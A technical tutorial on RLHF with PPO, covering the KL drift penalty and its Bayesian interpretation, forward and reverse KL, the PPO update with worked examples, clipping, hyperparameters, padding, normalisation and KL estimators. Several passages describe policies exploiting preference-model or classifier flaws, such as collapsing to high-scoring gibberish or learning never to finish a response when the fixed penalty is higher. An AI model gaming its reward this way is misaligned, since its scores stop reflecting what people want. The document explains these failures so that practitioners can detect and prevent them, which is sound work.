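Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for including the penalty. It keeps the policy from moving far outside the range of text where the preference model's scores are valid. It also acts as an entropy bonus, which helps preserve variety by rewarding the policy for spreading its probability more evenly over different outputs. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only the style and the researchers relied on the initial model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

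These reasons are independent. A perfect preference model would remove the first, and one trained on overall quality would weaken the third. The need for variety would remain, according to Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without a penalty, the objective is only the average score, so the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Better exploration during training would not prevent this collapse, because the collapsed policy is the one that maximizes the objective. Korbak and colleagues argue that even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that could write only one text.

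One objection to keeping a full distribution over outputs is that someone who asks for a translation or a summary wants only the best one. Korbak and colleagues reply that the distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. The first reply is stronger, because the second is about the most probable output of an ordinary model, while the objection is about the output that maximises a perfect score.

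Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without the penalty. Its reward came from the automatic sentiment classifier trained on product reviews, not from a model of human preferences. They printed two continuations for each of three unrelated book excerpts, and all six were an exclamation mark followed by "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average reward was about 8. The reward was the classifier's log-odds that a text was positive, so a reward of 8 corresponds to a probability of 99.97%.

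In those samples, the policy wrote the same text for every excerpt, which is the collapse the theory predicts. The text was also nonsense, because the classifier gave nonsense a very high score.

By the definition of KL divergence, subtracting KL(π, ρ) is the same as adding the policy's entropy and the average of ln ρ(y|x) over the policy's own text. The entropy term rewards variety, and the other term rewards text to which the initial model assigns high probability, which Korbak identifies with fluency. To help separate the two effects, a second run by Ziegler and colleagues kept only the entropy bonus, with a target of 30 nats. The continuations now differed from one another, but they were still gibberish, with fragments such as "Love this ride" and "instantly" recurring. The average reward was again about 8.

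The formula for the optimum explains the result. With only an entropy bonus, the best policy is proportional to exp(r/β), as if every string of tokens had been equally likely at the start. GPT-2's vocabulary allows more than 10¹¹² strings of 24 tokens, and almost all of them are nonsense. In the three-response example, an entropy bonus with β = 1 would cut the ordinary response's probability from 90% to 4%, because the bonus does not depend on how often the initial model wrote that response.

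These few samples show that variety and fluency are separate benefits, and that an entropy bonus provides only variety. They don't show how much nonsense a good preference model would fail to penalize, because they come from one task, whose classifier was trained on product reviews and was unlikely to score gibberish sensibly.

### The objective as Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives each possibility a probability before seeing the evidence. It multiplies each probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to give the posterior. The optimal policy has the same form, so Korbak and colleagues treat the initial model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. PPO with a drift penalty is then a form of variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for the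 one closest to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and describes it as mathematically the same as the standard justification of variational inference.

This reading applies most literally when β = 1 and the scores have not been rescaled. Score differences are then log-odds, so in the example the preference model predicts that labelers would choose the excellent response over the ordinary one by about 20 to 1. Under the initial model, the ordinary response is 90 times as likely as the excellent one. Multiplying the odds gives 20 to 90 for the excellent response, which matches the 0.15 and 0.67 in the table. At β = 0.5 the preference odds are squared, as though two independent labelers had made the same judgement, and the combined odds become about 403 to 90.

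*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this in terms of the strength of the evidence. A strong penalty corresponds to weak evidence and a modest update, while no penalty corresponds to treating the evidence as certain. As β approaches 0, the posterior concentrates on the highest-scoring response, however improbable it was initially. Responses that tie for the highest score keep their initial proportions. As β grows without limit, the posterior returns to the initial model.

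This view helps separate two kinds of error. The target distribution may be wrong because the score is wrong, or training may fail to reach the target. Ziegler and colleagues measured the second error on the classifier task with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They estimated the optimum without training, by drawing many continuations from the initial model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO's reward was still well short of the optimum for the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. So a policy from a normal-length run may have drifted further from the initial model than it needed to for the score it reached.

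The weighting method works only when the target is close to the initial model. At a divergence of 10 nats, a typical response from the target is about 22,000 times less probable under the initial model, so even a large sample contains few such responses. Filtering, which Korbak and colleagues describe as another way to sample from a posterior, has the same problem. In the three-response example, a program could draw from the initial model and accept each response with probability exp((r − 3)/β). The accepted responses would follow the optimal policy exactly, but each would take about 15 draws at β = 1 and about 72 at β = 0.5. Training requires computation in advance, but afterwards a single draw is enough.

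Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that models degenerate when trained to maximise reward without the penalty, and that comparable results come from Generative Distributional Control, which matches a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that the standard recipe succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. The evidence supports the view that having a target distribution is important, but it is less persuasive as a case against reward, because in the standard recipe the score determines where the target differs from the initial model.

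The Bayesian reading also leaves practical questions open, as its proponents acknowledge. It doesn't explain why the average score in an earlier experiment rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and it offers little guidance on training settings. In particular, it doesn't determine β, so developers have to choose it by other means, whereas in ordinary inference the data determine how much the evidence should count.

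### Which kinds of drift cost most

KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters. The penalty uses KL(π, ρ), often called the reverse KL, which averages log(π/ρ) over text that the policy generates. The forward KL, KL(ρ, π), averages log(ρ/π) over text that the initial model generates.

| Change to the policy | Reverse KL, nats | Forward KL, nats |
|---|---|---|
| It stops writing half of what the initial model writes and keeps the rest in proportion | 0.69 | Infinite |
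| It moves half of its probability to text that the initial model writes once in a billion attempts | 9.7 | 0.69 |

The standard penalty is therefore large when the policy produces text that the initial model would hardly ever produce, and small when the policy stops producing text that the initial model produces often. This suits two of the stated purposes, since gibberish and most text unlike the preference model's training data are improbable under the initial model. It does much less to preserve variety. If the initial model answers a question in two equally common ways, dropping one of them adds 0.69 nats of divergence, and the policy will drop it if the other scores sufficiently higher.

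A forward KL penalty would give a different optimum. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) presents the two objectives side by side. Under the forward version, the optimal probability for a response is βρ(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant larger than the highest score. With β = 1, the three responses in the example would get probabilities of 0.30, 0.04 and 0.66, compared with 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15 under the standard penalty. The excellent response gains far more because the forward KL rises only a little when the policy makes rare text more likely, provided that the policy keeps some probability on everything else.

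Experiments comparing the forward and reverse KL have given different results in different settings. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL worked better when training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematical reasoning, and suggested that the forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found the forward KL significantly better, but measured it against a makeshift distribution derived from the current policy instead of the initial model. The forward KL helped there because it did not force the policy to imitate that distribution closely. Neither experiment used a preference model, so it remains uncertain which direction is better for ordinary RLHF.

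The standard choice is also practical, because PPO already samples from the policy and the reverse KL needs no other samples. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes a similar argument about the divergence from the optimum: standard training minimises the reverse version because the forward version would require samples from the optimum, which are not available. The paper attributes the loss of variety to this, because a policy that cannot match the whole optimum does better to match part of it closely than to spread over all of it.

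*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it, and only if developers tune it carefully. Both explanations can be true. In the three-response example, the exact optimum loses nearly all its variety when β is small, and a policy that only approximates the optimum can lose more.

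### Fluent text with the wrong aim

The penalty compares the policy with the initial model and contains no information about which responses are good, so it can't correct a preference score that rewards bad ones. For example, a sign error led a policy trained by Ziegler and colleagues to write sexually explicit text.

The text stayed fluent even though the bug had reversed both the reward and the penalty. The most likely explanation is that the bug reversed the combined reward R and also reversed the penalty inside it, so the two reversals of the penalty cancelled out. Training would then have maximised −r − β ln(π/ρ), which has the wrong sign on the score but the right sign on the penalty. Reversing each term of R only once would give −r + β ln(π/ρ), which rewards drift and should produce gibberish. This explanation would also account for the paper's remark that flipping the reward would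 usually produce incoherent text.

The optimum for the reversed objective is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(−r(x, y)/β), which is the initial model reweighted towards the responses that people liked least. Suppose the initial model writes an explicit continuation 1 time in 100, the preference model scores it at −3, and everything else scores 0. At β = 0.5, the correct objective reduces the probability of an explicit continuation to about 1 in 40,000, while the reversed objective raises it to 80%. The reversed optimum's divergence from the initial model is about 3.2 nats, well below the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their ordinary sentiment runs.

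Neither the KL divergence nor a fluency check would have revealed the problem. The penalty was correctly keeping the output close to text that the initial model might plausibly have written, and the initial model could write explicit fiction. Detecting the error required someone to read the samples or check the direction of the preference score. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeler who saw something wrong stop the training run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets a worker halt the production line.

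## Running one PPO update

PPO uses each batch of responses to estimate which change to the policy's parameters would raise the objective J. It takes a few small steps in that direction, then discards the batch. A run repeats this cycle a few thousand times.

### The policy gradient

Let θ be the policy's parameters. For a single prompt, J = Σ π_θ(y) R(y), where the sum runs over all responses y and R is the combined reward. The gradient ∇J points in the direction of change in θ that raises J fastest.

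1. Both factors depend on θ, so ∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) ∇R(y).
2. The second sum is zero. R depends on θ only through the term −β ln π_θ(y), and π_θ(y) ∇ln π_θ(y) equals ∇π_θ(y), so the sum is −β Σ ∇π_θ(y). Probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0.
3. The same substitution turns the first sum into an average over responses that the policy itself writes: ∇J = E[R(y) ∇ln π_θ(y)].
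4. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so ∇J = E[Σ_t R(y) ∇ln π_θ(y_t | s_t)], where s_t is the prompt plus all the tokens before y_t.

Because of step 2, the code can compute R once and treat it as a fixed number, even though R changes with the policy.

This estimate is right on average but very noisy. Two changes reduce the noise without changing the average. A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the code counts only the rewards from that token onwards. The code can also subtract any number that doesn't depend on which token the policy chose, by the same argument as in step 2. PPO subtracts the value model's prediction V(s_t), which leaves the advantage A_t:

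∇J = E[Σ_t A_t ∇ln π_θ(y_t | s_t)]

Lambert describes this gradient as the product of a direction that makes a token more likely and the advantage, a number for how good the token was. If the policy gave the chosen token a probability of 0.10 and the advantage is positive, the gradient raises that token's raw output in proportion to 0.90 and lowers every other token's raw output in proportion to that other token's probability. A negative advantage reverses both changes.

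### The steps

1. Draw a batch of prompts and have the policy write a response to each. Store the probability of every token, π_old(y_t | s_t).
2. Give each finished response to the preference model, which returns the score r(x, y).
3. Run the initial model ρ over the same tokens and compute each log-ratio, k_t = ln π_old(y_t | s_t) − ln ρ(y_t | s_t). The reward for a token is r_t = −βk_t, and the last token also receives the score r(x, y).
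4. Have the value model predict V_t, the reward still to come just before token t. The value after the last token is zero.
5. Working backwards from the last token, compute δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t, then the advantage A_t = δ_t + γλA_{t+1}, then the value model's target G_t = A_t + V_t.
6. Normalise the advantages across the batch.
7. Take several gradient steps on the batch. At each step, recompute the ratio w_t = π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t) and reduce the policy loss, which is minus the average over tokens of min(w_t A_t, clip(w_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_t).
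8. At the same steps, reduce the value loss, which is the average of (V(s_t) − G_t)².
9. Discard the batch and start again with the updated policy.

The token rewards and advantages stay fixed during the update steps on a batch, but the policy changes. The ratio w_t corrects for the text having been generated by a slightly different policy. If a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, the current policy would produce it 1.3 times as often after the same prefix, so it counts 1.3 times as much.

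Step 5 is generalised advantage estimation (GAE). The quantity δ_t measures how far the outlook improved when the policy wrote token t. GAE adds up the later improvements with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0, only δ_t counts, so the estimate has little noise but is affected by any error in the value model. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the total reward that followed minus V_t. The estimate then no longer depends on later predictions, but it is noisier because it depends on everything the policy wrote afterwards. Values of λ around 0.95 are a compromise between the two.

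The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and is usually 1 in RLHF. At γ = 0.99, the final score of an eighty-token response would count for only 45% of its value at the first token, which would favour short responses for no good reason.

### A response of three tokens

Suppose the policy generates three tokens and the preference model scores the response at 1.0. The tokens' log-ratios to the initial model are 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, and we use β = 0.1, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

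| Token | Log-ratio | Reward r | Value V | Improvement δ | Advantage A | Target G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.10 + 1.0 = 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The three rewards add up to 0.87, the combined reward R for the response, which is the score of 1.0 minus 0.1 times the total log-ratio of 1.3. For the third token, δ is 0.90 − 0.7 = 0.20, and no token follows it, so the advantage is also 0.20. For the second, δ is 0.02 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.22, and adding 0.95 × 0.20 gives an advantage of 0.41. For the first, δ is 0.05, and adding 0.95 × 0.41 gives an advantage of 0.44.

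The first token's own reward is negative because the policy gave it a higher probability than the initial model did. It still has the largest advantage, because the response turned out better than the value model predicted at that point. Its advantage would be 0.05 with λ = 0 and 0.47 with λ = 1.

The choice of λ matters more in longer responses. At λ = 0.95, a temporal-difference error at the end of a 24-token response reaches the first token with a weight of 0.31. In an 80-token response, the weight is below 0.02. Early tokens then get credit mainly through the value model, which has to learn to raise or lower its prediction as soon as the response gets better or worse.

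Zheng and colleagues define the value loss with the plain sum of later rewards as the target, which here gives 0.87, 0.92 and 0.90. Many implementations use A + V instead, as the table does. The two targets are equal when λ = 1.

### What clipping does

The second token has an advantage of 0.41, so the first steps on the batch tend to raise its probability. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.13, the ratio is 1.3, which is above the upper limit of 1.2 set by ε = 0.2. The loss uses the smaller of 1.3 × 0.41 = 0.53 and 1.2 × 0.41 = 0.49. This value stays at 0.49 if the probability rises further, so its gradient is zero and the token stops contributing to the update.

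The minimum in the formula makes clipping one-sided. Had the advantage been −0.41, the unclipped product would be −0.53 and the clipped one −0.49. The minimum would then be the unclipped product, so the token would still contribute a gradient, lowering its probability, which had risen despite the negative advantage. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) sets out all the cases, which the following table gives for ε = 0.2.

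| Ratio w | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability |

With the ratio at 1.3, clipping removes this token's contribution to the gradient but does not pull the ratio back to 1.2. The ratio can still rise, because all tokens share the same parameters and gradients from other tokens keep changing them.

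The clip also has no effect if the code takes only one gradient step per batch. Before that step, the policy is still the one that wrote the text, so every ratio is exactly 1 and lies inside the limits. The gradient of w_t is then ∇ln π_θ(y_t | s_t), and the clipped loss gives the plain policy gradient derived above. The clip can act from the second step onwards, when the ratios have moved. A single step might raise a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.30, but the code would discard the batch without computing the new ratio. With one step per batch, the learning rate is therefore the main protection against a bad update.

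Even one pass over a batch can involve several gradient steps. Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 responses at a time and trained on them in groups of 32. The policy had already changed before they trained on the second group, so clipping could take effect within the first pass.

### Clipping and the drift penalty

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the current batch, while the drift penalty limits how far it moves from the initial model, which never changes.

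In the first batch, every log-ratio is zero, so the drift penalty has no effect and only the clip and the learning rate restrain the update. The clip limits how much the policy changes in each batch, but it resets with the next one. A token whose probability rose by the full 20% each time would go from 1% to more than 50% in 22 batches. Over a whole run, the drift penalty limits how far the policy moves.

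The original PPO work also included a version that replaces the clip with a penalty on the KL divergence from the sampling policy. Colletti and Holzinger show that this penalty can reproduce the clipped gradient exactly if its coefficient may differ for every token. The coefficient is zero where clipping leaves the gradient unchanged and −w_t A_t where clipping removes it. For the second token above, it is −1.3 × 0.41 = −0.53, which cancels the advantage.

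The proof is correct, but Colletti and Holzinger choose the coefficient to produce this cancellation, and their coefficient is negative for tokens with positive advantages. An ordinary penalty has a positive coefficient and always pulls towards the sampling policy. The clip switches off a token's gradient all at once, and the identity is most useful for designing gentler versions of it. Colletti and Holzinger ran their experiments on simulated robots, not language models. Both sides of the identity refer to the sampling policy, so it has no bearing on the drift penalty.

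He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, do connect clipping with the drift penalty. They argue that the two come into conflict as training proceeds. The policy has to stay near the initial model and near its own latest version at once, and the region that satisfies both shrinks as those two models separate. Their alternative combines two KL penalties, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

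E[A] − β [α KL(π, ρ) + (1 − α) KL(π, π_old)]

They prove that this equals a single penalty towards a blend of the initial model ρ and the current policy π_old, proportional to ρ^α × π_old^(1−α). This blend changes as the policy improves. If α is 0.5 and a response has a probability of 0.01 under the initial model and 0.16 under the current policy, the blend gives it about 0.04 before rescaling.

A 72-billion-parameter language model compared responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. Standard PPO's responses beat the starting model's 81% of the time. The win rate was 88% when both penalties replaced the clip and 90% when both penalties were used with the clip. In direct comparisons with standard PPO, these two versions won 59% and 60% of the time, respectively.

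Part of such a gain could come from a weaker drift penalty. If training with the combined penalty continued until the policy stopped changing, the divergence from π_old would fall to zero, and the policy would be the optimum of the ordinary objective with a coefficient of αβ instead of β. Win rates alone cannot rule this out. But He and colleagues also plotted reward against KL divergence, and their versions earned more reward for the same drift, and the gap widened at larger divergences. This is evidence of a real improvement, but the reward was the preference model's score, and no people judged the responses.

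### Settings that have worked

The settings in the table come from two projects. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 in 2019. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to reproduce OpenAI's later work on summarising Reddit posts.

| Setting | GPT-2, style tasks | GPT-2, summaries | Pythia, summaries |
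|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in the whole run | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Responses per batch | 1,024 | 512 | 512 |
| Batches, by division | 1,953 | 3,906 | 1,953 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Starting learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GAE λ | Library default | Library default | 0.95 |
| Clipping limit ε | Library default | Library default | 0.2 |
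| β | Fixed, or adjusted to reach a target divergence | Fixed, or adjusted to reach a target divergence | 0.05 |

Each gradient step used the whole batch, so clipping could act on three steps out of four. Huang's group had only 116,722 prompts and went through them about eight and a half times, generating new responses on each pass. They used the same learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, the preference model and PPO, without searching for a better one. They ran everything with four random seeds. GPT-3.5, a language model, rated the summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy above the human references nearly 80% of the time.

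They also clipped the value loss, so that moving a prediction more than 0.2 from its old value on one batch doesn't reduce the loss further. The loss for each token becomes the larger of (V − G)² and (clip(V, V_old − 0.2, V_old + 0.2) − G)². In the worked example, raising the first token's prediction from 0.4 reduces the loss on this batch only until the prediction reaches 0.6, although its target is 0.84.

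### Which restraints matter in practice

Zheng and colleagues tested the common additions to PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model, with prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Unmodified PPO collapsed. The policy learned a few patterns that the preference model scored too highly and repeated them throughout its responses.

The drift penalty made the clearest difference. At β = 0.05 it kept training stable for longer and visibly corrected the policy late in the run. Anthropic had earlier used 0.001 and seen little effect, perhaps because that value was too small to affect its scores. Changing the limit ε on the ratio had little effect, and clipping did not stabilise training as the drift penalty did. Colletti and Holzinger cite similar conclusions from robot-control research, where auxiliary implementation choices explained most of PPO's advantage over its predecessor.

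Zheng's group also kept the initial model as the comparison model in the ratio, so the importance-sampling correction used the same reference model as the drift penalty. Training fluctuated only in its later stages. Adding the drift penalty made training even more stable, but the final policy was worse.

Normalising and clipping the preference scores helped for a while. With clipping at 0.3 standard deviations, the divergence and the other measurements kept climbing, which suggested that longer training would end in collapse. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, without clipping, had no effect. An entropy bonus could work as well as the drift penalty, but some runs failed when its threshold changed by only 10%. Capping the size of the gradient made no visible difference. As expected, λ = 1 gave noisier advantages, while λ = 0 gave less noise but less stable training, and the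 group settled on 0.9.

Modifying the advantages and clipping the value loss together caused conflicts, so Zheng and colleagues advise against combining many fixes. Their final recipe normalises and clips the scores, adds the drift penalty, trains the value model before the policy starts to move, and mixes in some ordinary text prediction. Training was stable for 10,000 steps. People preferred the English policy to its supervised starting model on 62% of harmlessness prompts and preferred the starting model on 5%. For helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%.

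These comparisons are better evidence about stability than about quality. The group stopped many runs early, once the curves had diverged, and acknowledges that it prioritized stable training over the best final result. It tested only one model size, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to others.

### Padding and the end of the text

Responses in a batch have different lengths, but the hardware processes them as a rectangular block of tokens, so the code fills the gaps with padding tokens that the models must ignore. During generation, padding goes to the left of the prompt so that the response directly follows the prompt. The code must also number the positions as if the padding were absent. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the 2019 code, notes that generation collapsed when the code supplied these position numbers to a library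 function that already adjusts them. The losses, the KL divergence and the averages in advantage normalisation must also exclude padding.

Many programs use the end-of-text token as padding, but Huang and colleagues advise against it. Supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end-of-text token, and the model never learns to stop. PPO then starts from a policy that keeps writing until it reaches the length limit.

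The score also depends on the end-of-text token, because Huang's group trained the preference model on its output at that token alone. The outputs at other positions mean little. For one response they print, the output was 0.65 at the end-of-text token, 0.24 one token earlier and −1.83 two tokens earlier. Code that reads the wrong position can give a good response a bad score. If a response has no end-of-text token, its score is undefined.

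Their solution follows what they believe OpenAI did. The policy samples a fixed number of tokens, 53 in their case, and continues even after an end-of-text token. The code then replaces everything after the first end-of-text token with padding. A response with no end-of-text token gets a fixed score of −1, which teaches the policy to finish within the limit.

On some prompts, though, the −1 for an unfinished summary is higher than the score for a finished one. Two of the supervised model's summaries that Huang and colleagues print scored −3.4 and −4.0. On such prompts, a policy that can't score above −1 by finishing gains by never finishing.

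Dropout and a mismatched temperature distort the log-ratios to the initial model and can also interfere with PPO's clipping. With dropout on, the ratios differ from 1 before any update, so random noise affects which ones are clipped. In an informal test by Hugging Face, leaving the sampling temperature out of the log-probabilities made the KL divergence rise faster than expected and performance deteriorate.

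### Normalising advantages and rewards

Before the gradient steps, most implementations normalize the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. This keeps update sizes steady whether the preference model's scores vary a lot or a little. It does not change the trade-off between score and drift, because the code has already combined the score with the drift penalty.

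Normalisation can reverse the sign of an advantage. If the three tokens of the worked example were the whole batch, their advantages of 0.44, 0.41 and 0.20 would become 0.84, 0.56 and −1.41, and PPO would make the third token less likely even though it did better than expected. In a real batch with thousands of tokens, the mean should be close to zero and the effect small. A mean far from zero usually shows that the value model is lagging behind.

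Normalising the rewards is riskier, because a constant added to every token's reward adds up over the response, which changes the incentive to write more or less. Huang and colleagues tested the version in OpenAI's 2019 code, which subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and adds the mean back. With this step, summaries became shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the policies trained with and without it did about equally well.

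The formula may explain the shorter summaries. Adding the original mean back after the division adds a constant of mean × (1 − 1/standard deviation) to every token's reward. With a mean reward of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that constant is −0.08 per token, or −2.4 over thirty tokens, so longer summaries would receive a larger penalty.

### When sampling and training software disagree

Large training systems generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same parameters but compute slightly different probabilities. Computers round each result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total, as *Beyond Precision* (2026) explains.

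*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ratios that are easy to confuse in code. As an exaggerated example, suppose the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.080, while the training program computes 0.100 with the same parameters and 0.130 after some updates. The update ratio, which PPO clips, is 0.130/0.100 = 1.3. The mismatch ratio is 0.100/0.080 = 1.25, and it comes only from differences between the two programs.

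If the code uses the sampling program's probability as π_old, the ratio starts at 1.25, and clipping removes this token's gradient before the first step if its advantage is positive. If the training program recomputes the probability, the ratio starts at 1 as it should, but the text still came from a slightly different policy. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared both choices with a system whose sampling and training programs compute exactly the same probabilities. Neither choice fully removed the problem, and the mismatch alone could destabilise training under a wide range of settings.

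A common correction multiplies each token's contribution by the mismatch ratio. Extreme ratios would make the gradient very noisy, so truncated versions cap them and masked versions drop the affected tokens or responses. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics-olympiad problems, masks whole responses. The product of a response's token ratios depends heavily on its length. If eighty tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 2.2. *P1-VL* therefore uses the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 1.01 in this case.

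Other remedies reduce the mismatch at its source. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists using number formats with finer rounding, using matching low-level code in both programs, and replaying the sampling program's choice of subnetworks during training. The last applies to models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks.

The evidence on the corrections is mixed. In the comparison with the exact system, carefully configured combinations came close to it. *Beyond Precision* reports that the corrections sometimes only delayed the collapse, and it proposes a learning-rate schedule as a remedy. Much of this work does not use PPO with a preference model, but the ratio is the same. Errors accumulate over a response, so long responses are most at risk.

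### What to log

In Zheng's collapsed run, the losses converged steadily and the score kept rising, but human and GPT-4 evaluations showed no matching improvement. The divergence also rose, responses grew longer and perplexity fell. Two of Huang's runs with the 1-billion-parameter model reached divergences of about 50 and 85 nats for summaries of at most 53 tokens. Their combined reward R was higher than in the other runs, but GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the references less than 20% of the time. One policy had started to omit the spaces between words.

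The table below combines these observations with checks derived from the formulas. Some change in length and perplexity is normal early in training, since Zheng and colleagues saw it with every method they tried.

| Quantity | Healthy behaviour | Departure and likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio w before the first step on a batch | 1 for every token, apart from rounding | Other values: dropout, wrong temperature, padding errors or probabilities from the sampling software |
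| Share of tokens with clipped gradients | Small and steady after the first step | Rising: learning rate too high or too many steps per batch. Always zero: one step per batch or very small updates |
| Mismatch ratio between the two programs | Close to 1 throughout | Spreading out: numerical differences, or old parameters in the sampling software |
| KL divergence from the initial model | Starts at zero, rises and levels off | Steady climb: β too small or an exploitable preference model. Clearly negative average: log-ratios from the wrong model or the wrong text |
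| Preference score | Rises, then flattens, and samples improve too | Rises while samples get worse: over-optimisation. Falls from the start: wrong sign or wrong prompt format |
| Distribution of scores | Keeps roughly its original shape | Long tail: the policy has found patterns that the preference model overrates |
| Value loss | Falls early, then fluctuates | Stays high: poor starting point, low learning rate or tight value clipping |
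| Mean advantage before normalisation | Near zero | Persistently positive or negative: the value model predicts too little or too much |
| Response length | Changes gradually, then settles | Keeps growing: the preference model favours length. Keeps shrinking: a constant in the token rewards may penalise length |
| Responses without an end-of-text token | Few, and declining | Many: padding and end-of-text share a token, or the fixed score of −1 exceeds what finished responses earn |
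| Perplexity of the policy's own text | Declines slowly | Sharp fall: the policy repeats a fixed pattern |
| Size of the gradient | Steady, with occasional peaks | Repeated spikes: extreme ratios, extreme scores or very small standard deviations in normalisation |

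## Measuring the drift and setting the strength of the penalty

The drift penalty is β times a KL divergence, which is an average over every response the policy could write. Computing it exactly is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10³⁷⁶ responses of eighty tokens, so training code estimates it from the responses in the current batch. Developers use the estimate both to monitor drift and to limit it during training, but an estimator that measures drift well can fail completely to limit it.

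### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

At a single position in a response, the code could compute the divergence exactly by summing over the whole vocabulary. It would then need 50,000 probabilities from each model for every token, so most code keeps only the probability of the token that the policy chose. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators that need nothing more. Let u be the initial model's probability for the chosen token divided by the policy's:

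- k1 = −ln u
- k2 = (ln u)² / 2
- k3 = u − 1 − ln u

The first estimator, k1, is the log-ratio from the PPO update. It is unbiased because its average over tokens sampled from the policy is, by definition, the KL divergence. However, individual values vary widely, and many are negative. The k2 estimator squares the log-ratio, which removes the negative values and much of the variation, but its average is no longer exactly the KL divergence.

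The third estimator, k3, adds u − 1 to k1. Under the policy, u averages Σ π × (ρ/π) = Σ ρ = 1, so the added term averages zero and leaves k3 unbiased. This term, called a control variate, tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels much of the noise. Since ln u never exceeds u − 1, k3 is never negative.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the initial model gives A 0.25 and B 0.75. The true divergence is 0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln(2/3) = 0.144 nats.

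| Estimator | Value if the policy writes A | Value if it writes B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 | 0.549 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 | 0.079 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 | 0.049 |

On average, k2 is 12% too high. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 1,460 tokens with k1 but only 12 with k3.

Schulman ran a similar comparison on pairs of normal distributions, with ten million samples. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was only 0.2%. When the true divergence was 0.5, k1 was only slightly noisier than the others, but the bias of k2 was 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2.

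The advantage of k3 over k1 disappears when the policy has nearly stopped writing something that the initial model writes often. Suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.001 and the initial model gives it 0.5. The true divergence is 0.685, while k3 is 493 when the policy writes A and 0.19 otherwise. A sample of a few hundred tokens will probably contain no A, so k3 will average 0.19, less than a third of the true value, while k1 will average 0.69.

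Summing over the vocabulary at each position would reduce the noise without this risk, but it would use more memory. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces part of the random sampling with an exact average.

### Reading the logged value

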